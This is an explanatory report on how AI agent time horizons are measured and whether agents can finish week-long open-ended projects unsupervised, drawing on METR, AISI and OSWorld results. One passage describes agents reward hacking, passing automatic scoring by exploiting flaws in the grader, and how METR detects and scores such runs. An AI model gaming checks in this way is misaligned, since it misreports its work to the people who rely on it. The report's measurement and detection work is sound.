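# Unsupervised Completion of Week-Long Open-Ended Projects by AI Agents

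## What would it mean for an agent to finish a week-long open-ended project unsupervised?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and operate a computer through its screen. One proposed limit on the work a person can hand to an agent and leave unsupervised is the week-long open-ended project. Such a project would take a skilled person about forty hours, and its brief leaves the worker to settle part of the goal, the method or the standard of success. The evidence on whether agents can do this without help is mixed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that new measurements from the research nonprofit METR put the best models at tasks of about a working week. Agents do far worse on the freelance jobs that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered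 in *Remote Labor Index* and on the daily research inside AI companies that Naam examines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### From brief to delivery

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models and acts within an environment. A language model alone only produces text, so an agent also needs software around the model, called the scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and instructions and turns its text into actions.

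A run begins when someone writes a brief and starts the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the brief and a list of available tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a folder of files. The model outputs text specifying an action, such as opening a spreadsheet. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result (the spreadsheet's contents or an error message) to the model's next input. This cycle may repeat thousands of times on a long job. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold also has to store notes and bring them back when they are relevant. The run ends when the model outputs a message that the work is finished or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The contents of the folder at that point are the delivered work.

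The scaffold affects how well a model does. Before METR measures a new model, it picks a scaffold and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, according to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Any claim about what a model can do over a week is therefore also a claim about the scaffold it uses.

### Human time, running time and calendar time

Claims about how long an agent can work may refer to three different measures of time. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the task, and it measures the task's size. Running time is how long the agent works. Calendar time is the time between the brief and delivery, including any hours the agent spends waiting for an answer.

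METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. In its list of common questions, METR corrects the misconception that they measure how long agents work, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore finish a forty-hour project in an afternoon. It might also run for forty hours on something a competent person would finish in a morning.

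Public claims often leave the unit unstated. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's late-2025 statement that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. That figure is running time and doesn't show how long a programmer would have needed. OpenAI uses another unit, the "agent workday", which is eight hours of continuous running. By October 2026, its agents ran 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is nearly 46 hours of running per day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once.

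The three lengths came far apart in the rewriting of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator had agents translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates the human time at a full year for a small team. The calendar time was 11 days. As for running time, at one stage 64 copies of Claude were working in parallel, so a single hour on the clock could hold 64 hours of agent work. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the year is his estimate; nobody timed a team doing it.)

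How long a task takes a person also depends on who does it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, but they start each one without prior context, and METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelance contractors. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. On that estimate, a task that takes a contractor forty hours could take the expert four, and an agent that matched the contractor would save the expert half a day.

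### What each word requires

"Week-long" means forty hours of human labour, the figure that Lee (2026) also uses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The work must also be hard to divide into independent parts. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one without speaking to one another. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

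"Open-ended" is harder to define, and it helps to compare the Bun port with a very different project. The port was enormous, but almost nothing about its goal was left to decide, because the new program had to behave like the old one. Bun had a test suite with a million assertions, each a small statement of something the program must do. The tests were written in a language that did not depend on Zig, so anyone could run them unchanged on the new version to check its behavior. That makes the port a checkable task, one whose success a computer can test quickly and automatically.

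Now suppose a subscription company asks someone to find out why its customers leave. The worker first has to decide who counts as having left, including whether to count customers whose bank card expired or who moved to a cheaper plan. The company's records give the date of each departure but rarely the reason. The worker could compare leavers with stayers, read old complaints or phone former customers, and these methods may well give different answers. For example, people who agree to a phone call are an unrepresentative sample. Halfway through, the worker may find that most of the leavers were a poor fit from the start. The useful question would then be about the company's advertising, which changes the subject of the project. No test can check the finished report, and the head of sales and the head of product may disagree about whether it is any good.

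A skilled person could spend forty hours on a piece of either project. Lee observes that much workplace activity resembles the customer study, in that people may not know at the start what needs doing, goals shift along the way, and colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Benchmarks tend to resemble the port, partly by necessity. METR's own paper, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and so tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements.

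An open-ended task can still be checkable, though. "Make this program run as fast as possible" leaves the method open, but the result can be scored by running time. The customer study is hard to test for because its goal and standard of success are open as well.

An agent works unsupervised if no human intervenes between brief and delivery. An intervention is any human action during the run that changes what the agent does or delivers, such as correcting it, dropping a hint, choosing between drafts or repairing the work. By this standard the Bun port was supervised. For most of the 11 days, Sumner checked the agents' output for problems and had Claude revise the procedure when he found any. About two minutes into the full translation, for example, the agents were disrupting one another's unsaved changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands responsible. He also relied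 heavily on review by other agents, which does not count as intervention because no human takes part in it.

Two borderline cases need a rule. The first is detailed preparation by a human. Before the port began, Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude to produce a translation guide. Such preparation is part of the brief, but a detailed enough brief answers the questions that made the project open-ended. The second case is a person who starts five runs and keeps the best. Nobody intervened in any of the runs, but a human with good judgement chose between the drafts, and that choice may have been the hardest part of the job.

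A project is complete when the work is acceptable as delivered, which an agent's announcement that it has finished does not establish. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reporting on OpenAI's internal data, notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. If someone has to spend a day correcting the customer study, the agent has produced a draft that a person then completed. Passing the tests can largely show that a port is acceptable. Somebody has to judge a study, and one natural standard is whether the agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The share of projects that meet this standard is called the automation rate.

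### The ladder of supervision

Engineers graded human control over machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work, and the car industry has a similar scale for automated driving. For agents, Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four levels are enough for a commissioned project.

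At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves each step, as in the default mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Over thousands of steps, these approvals take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

At the next level, the agent plans and works by itself but stops to ask questions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for such stops in a sample of 500,000 turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between proposed approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access. Missing passwords have little to do with an agent's ability, but choosing an approach is a good part of what the client is paying for in an open-ended project.

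At the next level, a person reviews drafts. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent proposes a plan, and the user takes out the statistical analysis until the research questions are settled. Later the agent submits its references for the user to check, and the user comments on the document as it develops. The user never takes over the work, but the finished report depends a good deal on their judgement.

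On the top rung, the only one that counts as unsupervised, a person sees only the final work and accepts or rejects it. This is close to Feng and colleagues' observer role, in which a person can monitor the agent and do little else. Their approver role, in which a person approves only specified risky actions, is a marginal case. Simply approving a purchase doesn't change the work, but rejecting it with a suggestion is an intervention.

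People change how they supervise an agent, and those who don't approve each action may still be supervising it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code turn off step-by-step approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They watched for problems instead of approving each action.

An agent's level of autonomy is also partly a design choice. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user constantly, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple jobs. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, but this does not prove that they could not finish a project alone. Testing whether they can requires withholding help and then examining the result, since a long unattended run is not proof either.

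### Weak and strong readings

Whether agents have passed the limit depends on how strictly we interpret the claim. The weakest interpretation requires only that some agent has once completed, without intervention, a checkable software task that would take a human forty hours, regardless of how many other attempts failed.

A more demanding version requires success half the time across a collection of such tasks. METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, uses this standard, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) revisit the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A client would probably want a higher success rate, and METR also reports an 80% time horizon. Raising the success rate does not make the tasks more open-ended, however. A further version keeps the forty hours but replaces checkable tasks with commissions like the customer study, which people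 have to judge.

The strong reading requires reliable success on projects drawn from ordinary work, with the vague briefs and missing background that are usual in an office, and without excluding projects that are awkward to score. An agent could satisfy the weak reading many times and still fail this one, so people who cite different evidence may both be right about what they measured. Whether agents can meet the strong reading depends largely on how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to judge. MIT Technology Review called this the central question, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

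### Employment and AI research

How much help an agent needs matters as much for employment as the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent that needs its questions answered makes a skilled worker more productive, but the employer still needs the worker. An agent that can work unsupervised needs only someone to commission the project and accept the result. Freelancers are the most directly exposed because they sell finished projects. Salaried jobs usually also involve other work, such as noticing which projects are worth doing and dealing with colleagues. Witkin complains that people who share METR's chart often imply that models will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself says that a long time horizon doesn't mean jobs can be automated, because its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and come mainly from software and related fields.

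The stakes are higher in AI research because it produces better AI. A week's research is often an open-ended project in the sense above: someone picks a question, builds an experiment and decides what the result means. Rodriguez explains that if a company can hand a large share of its coding and experiments to its models, the next model arrives sooner and takes on more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. This is called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term in two ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which can happen while people are still answering agents' questions all day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. That would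 require agents on the top rung, working on projects far longer than a week.

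## How are task time horizons measured, and how long are they now?

A time horizon expresses an agent's results on a set of test tasks as a length of human work. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al.). Earlier tests could not show a long trend because new models soon got nearly everything right, and researchers had to move to harder tests whose scores weren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had built a test both easy enough to measure GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write a complex program in one go. METR put easy and hard tests on one scale by timing people on every task.

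### Tasks, people and runs

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The first contained 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person between one and thirty seconds. The second, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplied software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks METR has published, which is to write functions that process payments and avoid duplicates when the payments arrive asynchronously, from different time zones and in different currencies. People took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to METR's data. The 3,000-word specification leaves the programmer a lot to work out but little choice about the goal.

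According to METR, the professionals who supply the human times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five, or 25% longer. In a note on the method's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, METR estimates that ordinary averages would also make its human times about 25% longer.

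METR doesn't count failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

To test an agent, METR chooses a scaffold and then starts six independent runs on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Nobody answers questions or corrects mistakes during a run, so the runs are strictly unsupervised. A program then scores the result.

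Agents sometimes reward hack, meaning that they earn a passing score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before settling their scores. How they score these runs can change the horizon considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR measured in June 2026, had three values depending on how METR scored cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate, while counting it as a success raises it. Excluding it leaves fewer runs, and perhaps a different mix of tasks. For a commissioned project, failure seems the right score, since a client who discovered the trick would reject the work. But the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, so a failing score may understate its ability.

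### The curve and its formula

Each task now has a human time and a success rate. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. This suits a suite whose longest tasks take people roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. The formula is

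P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Setting P(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h / 4^(1/b).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These are roughly the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although its 16 hours was a lower bound. The ratio of the two horizons is 5.16, so b is ln 4 / ln 5.16, or about 0.84. For a one-hour task, (1/16)^0.84 is about 0.096, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.096, or 91%. For a forty-hour task, (40/16)^0.84 is about 2.17, so the predicted chance is 1/3.17, or 32%.

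The prediction for a week's work depends a good deal on the steepness. Naam gives the same model an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which makes b exactly 1. The predicted success rates then become 94% for an hour's work and 29% for forty hours.

These percentages are averages over tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If week-long projects behave similarly, running the agent again won't help a client whose project is one that it always fails.

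The 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers, not measured separately. If an agent improves on the hardest tasks, the curve flattens, which can shorten the 80% horizon even if the agent does no worse on easy tasks. METR acknowledges this in its note on limitations and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied such a curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He combined it with item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found this nearly true over most of the range but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are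 hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress, and estimates of a week-long horizon depend on whether the relationship stays linear beyond the tasks that people have timed.

METR estimates its margin of error by bootstrapping. A computer resamples the task families, tasks and runs, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the first published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note on limitations, its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

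### From one hour to sixteen

In the original paper, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the paper, had a horizon of just under an hour. METR kept testing more models during 2025, and by the end of the year the best ones could do most of METR's tasks.

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which by itself had a small effect on the results. It re-measured 14 models, and the table gives the results for five of them in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

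| Model | TH1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, so a doubling time depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

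On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitting procedure from producing extreme curves. The correction lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high.

By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit on its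 ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months may have been a statistical artefact.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in May. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media when the model reached roughly 16 hours, the upper end of METR's range. The day METR added the model to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks could show that a model had reached about two working days, but not whether it could handle a week of work.

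Even below that ceiling, most of the human completion times for long tasks were estimates. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 had times measured from people. According to METR's note, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, worried that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### The update of November 2026

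In the title of METR's next capability update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. Models again improved exponentially but remained weaker on work that requires judgement.

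Faisal takes the working-week figure from press coverage in The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that reach it. He also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for the frontier horizon. A working week is plausible given the earlier results, because going from 16 hours to 40 takes about 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at that rate, and six months had passed since METR published the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview.

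Another estimate points the same way, though it is based on general capability scores rather than measurements of long tasks. Naam describes a calculation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd started from Anthropic's internal index of general AI capability. Scores on a similar public index had tracked METR's horizons closely enough to give a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The calculation assumes that this relation still holds for tasks longer than those used to establish it, which the longer suite has to test.

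Both press accounts compare the reported doubling time of 3.6 months with an earlier one of about four months, whereas METR's original figure was seven. The new figure is equivalent to about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR found in January for models released since 2024 but faster than the 131 days for those released since 2023. Based on these figures, the fast growth of the past few years has continued, but there is no clear sign that it has sped up again.

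If the working-week figure is right, agents have met one of the standards for crossing the limit, which is to succeed half the time on a collection of mostly checkable forty-hour tasks. The weakest standard, a single success, requires much less. The curve for Mythos Preview already predicted that it would complete about 30% of forty-hour tasks, though few of METR's tasks were long enough to test this. If the 50% horizon were forty hours and the curve were as steep as in the worked example, the success rate would be 96% on one-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon would be just under eight hours, about one working day.

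### Are the tasks and the people representative?

Witkin argues that METR's chart reveals almost nothing of substance about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are contrived, citing METR's own paper, which lists ways they differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. In most of them a wrong turn only wastes time, whereas a programmer who deletes a customer's data can't simply try again.

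METR largely accepts this, saying that agents did worse on its messier tasks and worse still when people judged their work as a whole. It also warns that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. According to the note on limitations, the problem is hard to fix because AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade, so models are likely to be unusually good at such tasks. To avoid overestimating performance in real work, METR would have to build gradable tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on. Its choice of tasks may also introduce some bias, since it mostly aims to build ones that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two.

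This objection is strong against reading the chart as a forecast of office jobs, but weaker against the narrower claim about well-specified technical work. A model that can do debugging that would take a programmer two days has an ability that 2023 models lacked, even if the test was tidy. However, METR's tasks leave out much of what makes open-ended projects difficult, so even a very long horizon on clean tasks wouldn't show whether a model can handle that difficulty.

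Witkin's second complaint is that the people whose times define the scale are an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. In its note, METR concedes that most tasks have few timed attempts and that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, but it argues that such errors hardly affect the trend. Task lengths differ by a factor of thousands, so getting some of them wrong by half moves the points a little without changing the slope much.

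*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests that defence. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, even if it comes from one person or from an estimate. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

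METR's defence therefore holds for the trend, but whether agents have reached a working week depends on the horizon itself. If an error of that size affected a reported horizon of 40 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Leaving out failed attempts also makes horizons too short, while timing people who are new to a project makes them too long for anyone who already knows it. ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias, which METR's public data could not rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

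### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus praises METR's careful work on its tasks and the cautious wording of its technical report, but he thinks the chart's premise is flawed. He objects to ranking problems by how long they take people and to rating a model by the length of problem it gets right only half the time. Hardly anyone would keep a contractor who failed at half their jobs, so fifty per cent is a low bar.

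SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid programming jobs, found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. This is awkward for METR because pay should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and the note on limitations says that its author still doesn't know why the pattern is missing. On METR's own tasks, human time predicts success fairly well, apart from the flat stretch that Fithian found, but this may not hold for every collection of work.

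METR agrees that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand over all tasks up to that length. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious or hard to notice. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work people can automate. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

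The choice of 50% is mainly statistical. Successes and failures are both common near the middle of the curve, so a modest number of tasks is enough to locate the 50% point. METR's note estimates that a 99% horizon would require around 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. METR does publish 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate to the 50% ones, and it expects the same of higher levels.

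Although the growth rates are similar, the 80% horizon is only about a fifth of the 50% horizon on the curve from the worked example. An agent that completed forty-hour tasks 80% of the time would need a 50% horizon of about 206 hours, or five working weeks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the same curve gives a 98% horizon of only about ten minutes. METR has too little data at that end of the curve for the exact number to mean much, but a client who needs dependable work should expect a limit far shorter than the 50% horizon.

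## How much do time horizons differ between kinds of work?

METR's working-week figure comes mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Few week-long projects stay within those fields. An agent working on the customer study would have to search billing records, build spreadsheets and lay out a presentation, and its time horizon for that work could be much shorter than for debugging. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, was an early attempt to measure such differences.

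### Nine benchmarks and some improvised timings

METR used nine existing benchmarks and ran no new experiments. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take humans and find published scores for many models. SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench test programming. MATH and a mock version of the American school competition AIME test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions. OSWorld and WebArena test computer use, which means operating desktop programs and websites as an office worker would. Video-MME contains questions about videos, and RLBench tests robot control. METR compared these with its own software suite and with records of how far Tesla's driving software travels before the driver takes over.

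Most of the human times were rougher than those for METR's own suite. For SWE-bench Verified, METR used OpenAI's estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. He assigned LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard puzzles 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he prepared for job interviews. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people had completed only 72% of the tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), a later study of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, used a language model to estimate human times from a small sample of real ones.

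METR also lacked results for individual tasks on many benchmarks. An overall score isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve, so METR used the average steepness from its own suite, about 0.87 in the notation used above, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. If every task took ten minutes and an agent completed 80% of them, this steepness would give a horizon of about 50 minutes, but a curve half as steep would give about four hours. The method is most reliable when the score is near 50%. On METR's own suite, where the full data were available, its estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's and always within a factor of two.

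In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, so its steep trend was not limited to its tasks. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, so they were about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

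The method didn't work for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the number means little. A longer video doesn't make a question much harder, since someone looking for one scene can skip the rest.

METR calls each of these results noisy and trusts the overall pattern more. It also notes that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

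### Computer use, then and now

In March 2025 the best computer-use horizon was around two minutes, about 50 times shorter than those in the other domains. Part of the reason is that horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and people are very fast at using screens designed for them. An agent receives a picture of the screen and has to output the coordinates of each click. OSWorld reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents also did badly on WebArena, which lets them read the underlying structure of a web page as text.

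By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could complete 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld benchmark. Those tasks take people a median of about two minutes, so XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 longer ones, which take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the company's guide, matching receipts in an email inbox to charges on a bank website, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim.

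Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the share it passes. An expenses claim with the right receipts but the wrong total could earn most of the partial credit, even though a finance department would reject it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and had a partial score of 49.5%. Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a completion rate of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for a computer-use model with over a trillion parameters.

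Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any longer task.

Scores have risen since then. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Claude Opus 5 with a full-completion rate of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.25% and 69.56%. Steel.dev lists the same Meta model at 32.0% on its own leaderboard and warns that results come from runs with different step limits, graders and benchmark versions. Small differences between scores therefore mean little. Even on Snorkel AI's list, Opus 5 completed fewer tasks at its "xhigh" reasoning setting than at the lower "high" one, although its partial score rose.

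OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are so high that they appear to include partial credit, so comparing them with Opus 5's 44% would be a mistake. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, charts only full completion, which is the relevant measure for a project that has to be acceptable as delivered.

None of these sources gives a time horizon, but METR's shortcut allows a rough estimate. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took the median 1.6 hours, Opus 4.8's full-completion rate would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes. Its score on the older two-minute tasks gives about 13 minutes. The 20-minute estimate may be too high, because it implies success on about 40% of half-hour tasks, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did much worse than that on their shortest tasks. Software horizons were 16 hours or more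 by then, roughly 50 times the 20-minute estimate. The same calculation gives about 75 minutes for Opus 5.

OSWorld 2.0 is closer to ordinary office work than METR's suite, because agents must find information that the brief leaves out. It is easier than an unsupervised project in one respect, because some tasks have gaps that only the user can fill, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. If a person gave those answers, they would count as interventions.

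### A separate series for cybersecurity

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it says the results therefore understate what the models can do.

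In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same rate for some areas of AI performance. By February 2026 AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over a similar period, so data from two organisations with different tasks and timings give nearly the same rate. This agreement is weaker evidence about work in general, because METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

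Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin, leaving few tasks in its set hard enough to measure them. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

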